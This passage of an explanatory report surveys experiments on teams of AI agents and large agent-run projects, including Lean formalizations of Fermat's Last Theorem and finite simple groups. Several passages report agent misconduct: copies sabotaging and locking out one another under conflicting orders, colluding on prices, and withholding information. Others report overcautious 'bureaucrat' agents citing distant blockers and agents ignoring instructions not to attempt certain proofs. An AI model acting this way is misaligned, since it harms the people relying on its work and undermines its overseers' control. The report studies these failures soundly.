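These figures estimate how much extra computation resulted from failures of coordination. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Across all six sets of tasks, single agents failed about 53% of the time and independent teams about 63%, or 1.2 times as often. Amplification also did not reliably predict a team's success once the analysis accounted for other features of the team, such as how efficiently it used its turns. The later version of the paper reports modest evidence (p = 0.03) that amplification matters in combination with how well a single agent does.

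A lead agent that checks work therefore probably prevents a good deal of waste and a smaller number of wrong answers. This may overstate the benefit, because the independent teams had no way to choose among their members' answers, and a simple vote might have removed some of the same errors. On computer administration tasks, a lead agent made results worse.

### The search for a best team size

Two studies from 2026 looked for the size at which a team of identical agents does best. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything the others had said, and the first copy then gave the group's answer. The small versions of the two open models tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, did not benefit from working in groups. The large versions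 often improved up to a certain group size and then got worse.

Larger groups also have longer conversations, and models sometimes perform worse on long texts. To separate the effect of group size from that of length, Li and colleagues padded the conversations with neutral filler until they were all the same length. On abstract algebra, the large Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Coordination therefore seems to cause some of the decline in large groups.

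But the researchers asked only 17 questions in each subject, three times each. Groups of four agents gave 37 correct answers out of 51 and groups of eight gave 33, a difference too small to establish that four is the best size. The evidence that large groups can lower accuracy is stronger. On logical reasoning, the large Llama model's score fell by about 27 percentage points, or 14 answers out of 51, from one agent to eight. On philosophy, its score fell and then partly recovered in the largest groups, which doesn't fit a single best size.

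Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents write web applications using the model Kimi K2. They report that the best team size was about eight, meaning that each agent used the fewest *tokens* (the words and parts of words that models read and write) at that size. But fewer tokens per agent can still mean more tokens overall. Suppose one agent writes a program with 1,000 tokens, and eight agents write an equally good one with 4,000. Tokens per agent fall by half, but the total is four times as high. In the experiment, total tokens kept rising with team size, and the researchers did not measure whether larger teams wrote better programs, so the result is little help in choosing a team size.

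### Brooks's surgical team

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues tested a team modeled on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator divides the program among specialists, such as a designer and a tester, who communicate mainly with the coordinator. On five small applications, the surgical team completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that assigns agents roles from a software company. The surgical team also used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so better organization may explain only part of the difference.

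The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closer. The surgical team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with only five applications. Both used about the same number of tokens. The team took 34% longer on average, though most of the delay came from one application.

The experiment also leaves out the feature Brooks cared about most, the gifted surgeon. Its coordinator only assigns and assembles other agents' work, and all the agents run the same model. The result supports limiting who talks to whom, but doesn't show whether it helps to have one outstanding member design everything.

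### Debates among copies

Copies of a model help one another less when they all work on the same question. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies answer a question, read the others' answers and revise their own twice. They expressed the variety of the final answers as an effective team size. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters.

On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 debating copies gave no more variety than a single agent. The copies already had a correlation of about 0.97 before they saw one another's answers, so debate did not cause most of this agreement. On difficult arithmetic problems, where the copies could answer with any number, the correlation rose from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 after it, and a group of 30 then had an effective size of about 1.8. When each copy saw only its own previous answer, the effective size was about six.

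This loss of variety had little effect on accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, the groups' accuracy started at 10% and rose by about 18 percentage points when the copies reread their own answers, and by about 16 when they read one another's. The copies gained from checking the problem again, and seeing the others' answers added nothing measurable. It also took far more computation, because every copy had to process the answers of all the others.

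Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to groups of two, three and five agents, then used it to predict the effective size of groups of up to 30. The predictions were wrong by 5% to 12% on average, which suggests that a trial with a few agents can show when adding more is pointless.

The table shows the largest effective size a debating group could reach, no matter how many members it had. Only mixing different models raised this limit.

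| Test | Copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Equal mix of Qwen, Llama and Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Difficult arithmetic | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Even the mixed groups were worth fewer than three independent members. Companies train their models on similar material, so models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

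Stronger models had even lower limits. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, had an effective size of 1.02. This is less worrying because the model was right 87% of the time when working alone, and ten agents who all give the right answer also have an effective size of one by this measure. But there was also a firm limit on a measure that counted only whether members were right or wrong on the same questions. On that measure, shared success and shared failure both reduce what a vote can add.

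Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The only commercial model in these debates was the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These limits, like any limit on effective team size, do not apply to groups that divide their work.

### Near-identical choices

Larger models make similar choices too. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of a model started work on a software project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their own version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate trials chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have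 learned from one another's mistakes.

Such similarity can turn a small mistake into a large one. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon flooded the system with programs that contacted it 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one trial they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

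Similarity can also help agents act together. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each one to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. Even when they couldn't send messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Their coordination was a problem because people running a market would want sellers to compete.

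Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and run on different companies' models. Results from Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed groups suggest that different models alone provide only modest variety.

### Using the member who knows best

A group whose members differ can also fail if it does not listen to the right one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise from human psychology, in which a crew stranded on the Moon ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. They gave one agent the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams ran on two small older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

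After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had about 80% more error than the expert's, whether or not the researchers had told the team who the expert was. The other agents tended to propose compromises. When the expert argued that a heater was nearly useless, for example, another agent suggested moving it to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse. Larger teams also did worse in a comparison of teams of two, four and eight agents. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, because it diluted the suggestions of an agent trying to mislead them.

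Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams of models, some as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on academic questions. They report that teams fell 6% to 41% short of their best member, defined as whichever model was right on each question. No one could know in advance which model that would be, and chance alone raises the standard. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time.

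The teams scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the best single model for each test on four of the five tests, and 10.5 points lower on the fifth, a mathematics test. When the researchers told the teams which member was likely to know most about each question, they beat the best single model on three tests by 5 to 8 points. They still scored lower on every test than they would have if they had adopted a correct answer whenever a member had one. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the teams' main problem was failing to make use of an expert, not failing to identify one. The Moon exercise supports this, since naming the expert there made almost no difference.

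### Hidden profiles

Combining facts that different members hold is harder than deferring to one expert. Anthropic tested this with hidden profiles like those Stasser and Titus gave to students. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. Each model played 400 rounds.

Groups running Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran on, so the weaker models could judge the evidence but their groups failed to put it together.

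Most human groups in the original experiment failed too. They had three options and a different set of facts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Neither the students nor the agents had anything to lose by mentioning what they knew.

Pappu and colleagues ran a version of the student president exercise with their two older models. When each agent knew the decisive facts about one candidate, the teams' rankings had 66% more error than the expert standard. When the researchers told every agent who knew what, the excess fell to 17%, with a margin of error about as large. Naming each member's specialty may therefore remove much of the excess error, at least when someone knows the specialties in advance.

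### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

The experiments described so far involved problems small enough for a single agent to attempt. Anthropic also tried two larger jobs. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search alone, each in an assigned part of the code.

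With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Most of this difference arose because the cooperating agents used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the cooperating agents found about 9.9 flaws and the independent agents about 3.2, which is still a threefold advantage.

The cooperating agents could also search anywhere, while the independent ones were told to stay in each project's core code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core. Counting only the flaws inside it, the cooperating agents found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable with the independent agents' three. A fairer test would have let the independent agents search anywhere too.

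Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the cooperating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the others found, despite using four times as many tokens. Because the two methods found partly different flaws, someone who wants to find as many as possible should use both, much as the Manhattan Project paid for several ways of enriching uranium.

Cooperation did change how the agents worked. They built tools for themselves and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw, as Becker and Murphy's theory would predict. Anthropic expects this specialization to beat independent searching in the future, but the experiment doesn't yet show that it does. The choice of model made a larger difference, since 45 cooperating agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

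### Building a game together

An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search, but Anthropic's second job, building a text-based fantasy game, required agents to fit their work together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Agents submitted sets of changes, which then had to be merged into the common version of the game.

With the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of submitted changes that agents merged into the game fell steeply as groups grew. Groups of 80 agents submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of what they submitted, even in large groups.

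Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents managed this mainly by avoiding shared files. The typical agent worked almost entirely on files of its own, so few changes could conflict. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, combined a high merge rate with a good deal of work on shared files. Separate files are sometimes the right choice, as with Brooks's modules, but they help only if the parts eventually work together.

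Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some groups organized themselves, others received a list of teams to form, and in others one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest. This made little difference. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, whose centralized teams often did much better than independent ones, because Anthropic's groups without a chief executive weren't isolated. They could still talk on a forum and form teams. The experiment also can't show which structure makes better games, because all the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to play, and their controls were incomprehensible.

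Like the number of commits in the open-source studies, the share of merged work doesn't show whether the code was worth adding.

### Whether abler models coordinate better

Several of these results suggest that coordination improves as models do. Newer Claude models merged more of their work in large groups, and the strongest one was far better at hidden profiles. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four others, one of whom sometimes lied. Newer models were better at working out whom to believe. In Li and colleagues' study, discussion sometimes helped the large models but did not help the small ones. Martin also reports that the 1,000 agents who proved Fermat's Last Theorem managed without the specialized coordination platform that an earlier team on an older model had needed, though they could use that team's lemmas.

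Other studies found that capable models can work together badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks in which they were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found that models that do well alone often do much worse when they collaborate, and that letting the stronger model start helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one.

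Anthropic gave agents conflicting orders by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model began to sabotage the others. With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce, while most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. But the Mythos models often shut the others out before making peace, so their greater ability helped them win the fight faster as well as end it.

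Newer models seem to coordinate better, but not simply because they are more intelligent. Despite their greater general ability, o3 did not beat o3-mini, and Mythos Preview shared code less well than Sonnet 5. The largest improvements come from one company's tests of its own models, and each new model differs from the last in its training as well as its ability. Developers may have trained recent models to work in groups, which would improve coordination without making any single agent more intelligent.

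The failures also have more than one cause. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* replaced one side of the agents' communication with an automatic system to test whether a model was unable or unwilling to cooperate. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had been withholding information. A group of capable agents that fails a test may therefore succeed with a few added lines of instructions.

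## Large projects carried out by teams of AI agents

The agents in Anthropic's game experiment could fit their code together, but the games were bad. In 2026 other teams of agents finished much larger jobs, most of them in mathematics. Like the history of the Manhattan Project, these cases have no comparison group, and successes are more likely to become public than failures. Companies also use the successes as advertising. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes the proof by 1,000 agents as a show of strength to launch a new model.

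### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^n + *b*^n = *c*^n if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long, omits steps that expert readers can fill in, and relies on a large body of earlier work.

To *formalize* a proof is to rewrite it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. The writer has to include even trivial steps and formalize any earlier results it relies on that nobody has formalized yet. This takes people a very long time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prove2Me* that a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has five years of funding, and that its leader, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, said he could not do it alone.

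In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formalized mathematics. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. They followed three mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to discover the argument themselves.

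Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform the agents used later. Excluding routine code, only about 7% of the final proof came from the failed attempts.

### How the shared graph worked

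The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, designed the platform with his collaborators at Columbia.

Suppose an agent wants to prove statement A and notices that A would follow from B and C. It writes a proof of A that assumes B and C, and Lean checks this proof. B and C then become open tasks. Other agents can prove them without reading the proof of A, or split them into smaller statements in the same way. Once B and C are proved, the proof of A is complete without further changes. The links between statements form a graph, which agents can use to find unproved statements that are ready to work on.

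Teams of agents did badly at crafting objects in Minecraft because each step needed the result of the one before. The steps of a mathematical proof also build on earlier ones, but agents can work on them in any order, because proving a later step requires only the exact statements of the earlier steps, not their proofs. A team can therefore divide a long chain of reasoning among its members, provided that someone can work out the intermediate statements in advance.

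Chen and colleagues explain why agents can't simply divide up a shared set of files. When one agent changes a file, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents working on the same files interfere with one another. On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a statement after it is submitted, so others can safely build on it. If a statement turns out to be false, an agent can submit a disproof. In a smaller project, one agent proposed an intermediate step and a second disproved it. The first then added a missing condition, and the corrected step completed that part of the proof.

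### Which management functions the graph and checker replaced

A human project of this size would have managers to assign tasks, collect progress reports and inspect the results. The table shows who or what did these jobs in the September project.

| Management function | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Peng |
| Choosing the overall route | Mathematicians, through their published proof |
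| Setting priorities | The agents, with occasional instructions from Peng |
| Dividing the work | The agents, by splitting statements |
| Showing which tasks were available | The graph |
| Recording progress | The graph |
| Inspecting finished work | Lean |

Peng's instructions were brief, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." The graph and Lean therefore replaced most routine supervision, but not the decisions about what to prove or the general plan.

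They also reduced several of the losses that economists describe. A statement a hundred levels below the main theorem is as precise as the theorem itself, and Lean checks every link between them, so control loss does not build up as it does in Williamson's hierarchy. The agency problem shrinks too, because a statement stays open until Lean accepts a proof, and an agent therefore gains nothing by reporting unfinished work as finished. And 50 agents that read one shared record don't need 1,225 separate lines of communication.

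This fits what Anthropic observed in its August study of groups of agents. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. On Prove2Me, an agent can treat its colleagues as a tool that takes in a statement and eventually returns a proof.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone accidentally stated Fermat's Last Theorem for values of *n* both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be easy to prove because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept the proof. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics.

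For Fermat's Last Theorem this is a minor problem. People need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, and a program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib. An intermediate statement that differs from its counterpart in the published proof does no harm as long as the final theorem follows from it. Inspecting a few lines can therefore be enough for people to trust the 13 million lines of code.

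### Whether the platform made the difference

The agents failed before they had Prove2Me and succeeded afterwards, which suggests that it helped. But nobody ran the same model with and without it under otherwise equal conditions, and both accounts come from organizations connected to the platform.

The proof by 1,000 agents in November shows that Prove2Me isn't essential. Martin reports that these agents worked without it and without a researcher steering them. They kept their code in a shared repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Lean still checked everything. A lead agent assigned work to the helpers, which brought back some conventional management.

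The team also had a newer model and a great deal of help with planning. Anthropic gave it the necessary definitions, a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved. The result suggests that a simple shared record can be enough when the model is capable and someone has already planned the main steps.

The larger team finished in about a ninth of the time, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But it also had a head start and a newer model, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from having more agents. Many of the 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting, since each wrote only about 70,000 tokens an hour. If the first team had 50 agents, each wrote about 455,000 tokens an hour. Even if it had 100, each wrote more than three times as many an hour as an agent in the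 larger team.

Hardware also limited the size of the team. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

### Three other projects

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used agents to formalize a graduate textbook on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had agents work on a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a computer can run.

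| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of code | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Occasional instructions from one researcher |
| Finite simple groups (October) | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| Textbook (spring) | 30,000 short runs | 1 week | 130,000 | A handful of interventions |
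| C compiler (February) | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | One researcher, who designed the tests |

The compiler cost just under $20,000, and Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the textbook cost about $100,000. The September proof of Fermat's theorem used about 6 billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the price of $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The full cost would be higher because developers also charge for the text that models read, which accounted for about 86% of the textbook's cost.

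### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list of finite simple groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker study the roles of trust and consensus in this effort. Trust was an imperfect substitute for checking, and the proof mathematicians announced in 1983 had a gap. Filling it took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

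The AI company Axiom involved more people than Anthropic did. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They gave the agents an initial blueprint drawn from 139 papers and books. 虎嗅网 reports that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks.

The agents had to depart from the published proof at 34 noteworthy points. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument relied on a false claim. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to repair the argument with a new theorem. The project therefore included some discovery, but it drew on outside experts for the hardest repair.

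In November 2024, a contributor to the Lean community's discussions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI. The contributor thought its proof needed much less mathematical machinery than that of Fermat's Last Theorem but was hopelessly long for people to formalize. If that is right, Axiom's agents succeeded mainly through higher throughput, like the team of accountants with an audit deadline.

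*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a separate project at Tsinghua University, whose system, FormaTheoria, formalized four theorems from the classification in about seven months. Fifteen people had needed six years for one of the four. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks at the same time but made changes one by one when they might affect the whole proof. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence, a rare measurement of what parallel work adds. Its shared map also recorded failed approaches so that agents would not repeat them.

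### The textbook and its bureaucrats

The textbook project resembled an ordinary software company much more closely. Some agents translated the book's statements into Lean and others proved them. Every proposed change went to two reviewers, one for the mathematics and one for the code, and then joined a single queue to be merged into the shared version. Reviewers made up nearly half of the 30,000 runs but used only about 6% of the tokens.

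The agents proved all 340 of the chosen theorems and definitions. But agents working on three different chapters each wrote their own definition of the same mathematical object. When they noticed, they wrote a shared definition. The agents on two of the chapters adopted it, while those on the third had already built 8,000 lines on their own version and kept it.

A harder object had two definitions, each wrong in a different way. Agents proved the statements that were true under these definitions and left comments and counterexamples for those that were false, but nobody investigated the cause across the whole project. Lean could not detect the mistake directly, because proofs that use a wrong definition can still be valid. People checked some of the important statements, but Gloeckle and colleagues acknowledge that individual mistranslations may remain.

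The queue became a bottleneck because work that was ready to enter often no longer fitted the latest version. When agents gave up and reported the problem, the system started more agents, which made the congestion worse. About half the tokens went to agents that were cut off by the researchers' restarts. Other agents were told not to prove difficult results that the book only mentioned, but tried anyway.

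When the rules required agents to document everything that blocked them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained at length why a distant problem prevented them from working. Looser rules produced more initiative but also more duplication. These agents had no promotions to seek and no rivals to fear, so bureaucracy can arise without ambition when rules make explaining a delay an acceptable result.

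The researchers interrupted the project several times to change instructions, add roles and have separate agents investigate what was delaying it. They suggest that a dependency graph would have helped, and Prove2Me later supplied one.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalized another textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines on two consumer subscriptions worth about $400. They caution against concluding that the platform made formalization 250 times cheaper, because the books, models and pricing methods all differ. But the result shows that a project of this length doesn't always need thousands of runs.

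### The compiler and the missing boundaries

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 agents without a manager. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on the task, merged its changes and moved on to whichever task seemed most obvious next. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests the agents used to check whether their code worked.

At first each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, because that was a single job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

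Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault lay in the selected files or their interaction with the rest. Different agents could then fix different bugs at the same time, even though the size of the team, the model and the goal had not changed.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of computer chip and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one part of the job, and its own versions of two supporting tools had bugs. Its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off, even though Carlini had assigned an agent to improve this. New features often broke old ones, and he could not fix some of these problems despite trying hard.

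The result depended on the model as well as on how the agents were organized. Carlini had given earlier versions of Claude the same challenge. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

### Divisible work and cheap checking

All four projects had work that agents could divide and a fast, inexpensive way to check each part. Adding agents helped little when either was missing. The compiler team stalled when all its agents faced the same bug, and the textbook team struggled with definitions whose correctness Lean could not check. These two conditions explain the successes better than any particular form of organization does, since the projects variously used a lead agent, specialized roles or no manager.

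A team can safely accept work from an unreliable colleague if the work is easy to check. Suppose an agent produces a correct proof on only one attempt in ten, and checking a proof takes almost no effort. After 30 attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one proof is correct, and the team will know which one. If nobody can tell good work from bad, the team is left with 30 answers that are mostly wrong.

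These cases do not show that the teams could do projects that one agent could not. DAPLab considers the Fermat proof too large and interconnected for any single agent, but nobody gave a single agent the same graph and enough time. A lone agent on a long project also forgets what it did earlier, so it might benefit from a written record almost as much as a team does. One agent can also do a large project alone. Gloeckle and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite work by Josef Urban in which one coding agent formalized introductory topology in roughly 130,000 lines, though that material is easier than the combinatorics textbook.

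The agents in these cases also didn't have to find an approach, which is the hardest part of many projects. Wiles and his predecessors had already divided the proof into steps, and compiler designers have known the main parts of a compiler for decades. In this respect the agents resemble the smallpox vaccinators, who carried out a method that others had worked out.

Agents have since solved a problem that had no known method of solution. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. One agent would need about 100 years to work the same total number of hours.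 The agents may have combined partial ideas that none could have found alone, or they may simply have made enough attempts for one to succeed. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a one-in-5,000 chance of success, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded.

Even there, other mathematicians can check the proof. A company that chooses a strategy may wait years for the result and still not know whether another choice would have been better. The game experiment is closer to this situation, because its agents could tell whether their changes merged but not whether the game was enjoyable. The formalization projects are therefore strong evidence about jobs such as fixing software that has good tests, but weak evidence about management, policy or research in which experts disagree about what counts as success.

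Indivisible work can sometimes be made divisible. Carlini's test with GCC turned one problem into many small ones, and Prove2Me split a long argument into thousands of separate tasks. But Carlini needed a working compiler to compare against, and Prove2Me needed a language in which a computer can check every claim. Shared records can also help agents do harm, as in recent security incidents where agents benefited from what other agents had shared.

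## Where a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" resembles human institutions and where it does not

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the possible benefits of AI, Dario Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to sum up his definition of powerful AI. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, spend weeks on a task without supervision, and direct robots or laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could take on unrelated tasks or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps after some had extra training for particular jobs.

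The definition leaves open how well the copies would collaborate. Human collaboration varies widely, since people worked together to eradicate smallpox, but NASA also lost a spacecraft because two teams used different units of measurement.

Amodei does not think that intelligence alone would solve every problem quickly. He compares it to pilots in an air force, since hiring more pilots does little if there are too few planes. Five things could hold the country of geniuses back. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Chaotic systems are nearly impossible to predict far ahead, even for a very intelligent forecaster. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people are allowed to do. Finally, the laws of physics make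 some things impossible.

He expects AI systems to find ways around many of these limits in time. In biology, he estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, and that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, and that some came decades later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

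This evidence suggests that researchers' ability matters more than their number. In Amodei's account, larger numbers help because most of the discoveries are independent, so different groups can pursue them at the same time.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) imagines the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and all taking ten mental actions for every one of ours. It adds that the analogy is imperfect because the AI systems' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien.

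### Geniuses and limited members

No human institution has had 50 million members like those of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Firms, armies and laboratories are made up of people who each know a few subjects, get tired and forget things, so their record can't show how much one AI genius could do. At most, it suggests what someone might gain by organizing many of them.

People benefit from working together partly because they fill gaps in one another's knowledge. Copies of an AI model may benefit less from sharing what they know, because a model that knows both chemistry and statistics can do both jobs. The copies would still gain from working at the same time.

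In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI workers to specialize in complex skills but have most of their factual knowledge in common, because facts take little space to store. He points out that Llama-7B, a small model, already stores more information about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

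*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, argues that corporations are already superintelligent, so people have long experience of living with superintelligence. Economists routinely treat organizations as having preferences, and organizations are effective at getting what they prefer. The post counts an organization's computers as part of it, so a firm that buys better software is already making itself more intelligent. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") calls corporations a kind of AI that uses people as components. It is less reassuring because it raises the possibility that a corporation's goals will drift far from those of the people in it.

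Under Bostrom's distinctions, corporations can partly count as superintelligent, since they come closest to his collective superintelligence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that they are superhuman at mental work that many paid people can do in parallel. At other work, they range from worse than one person to about as good as a very able one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who wrote much of Arbital, proposed a stricter test. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient if people cannot find a better way for it to reach its goals. A comment on the AI Impacts survey illustrates this with chess. If a modern chess program's move looks wrong to a grandmaster, the grandmaster should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Nobody should trust a corporation that much, because outsiders often notice its mistakes before it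 does. If a corporation were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear power plant anyone can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

An organization can fail this test, as Yudkowsky rightly says corporations do, and still be dangerous. The Manhattan Project, for example, built the atomic bomb despite missing its early schedules.

Another reply is that adding members increases an institution's breadth more readily than its depth. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any doctor, but its diagnosis of a single patient is usually about as good as its best specialist's. Collecting many ideas and choosing the best one adds depth, but slowly. Suppose people's plans are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, with an average of 50 and about two thirds of scores between 40 and 60. The best of ten plans will score about 65 on average, the best of a thousand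 about 82, and the best of a million about 99. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore raises the best score about as much as going from one person to ten.

The group also has to recognize its best plan. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that expert commentators took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won. A committee of those experts would probably have rejected the move if one of them had suggested it.

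Size doesn't make an organization react faster. An office can process a thousand applications a week and still take a month to finish each one. Because corporations are slow, governments have time to respond to what they do. Governments may not have that time with AI copies, which would each think faster than a person.

### Which lessons carry over

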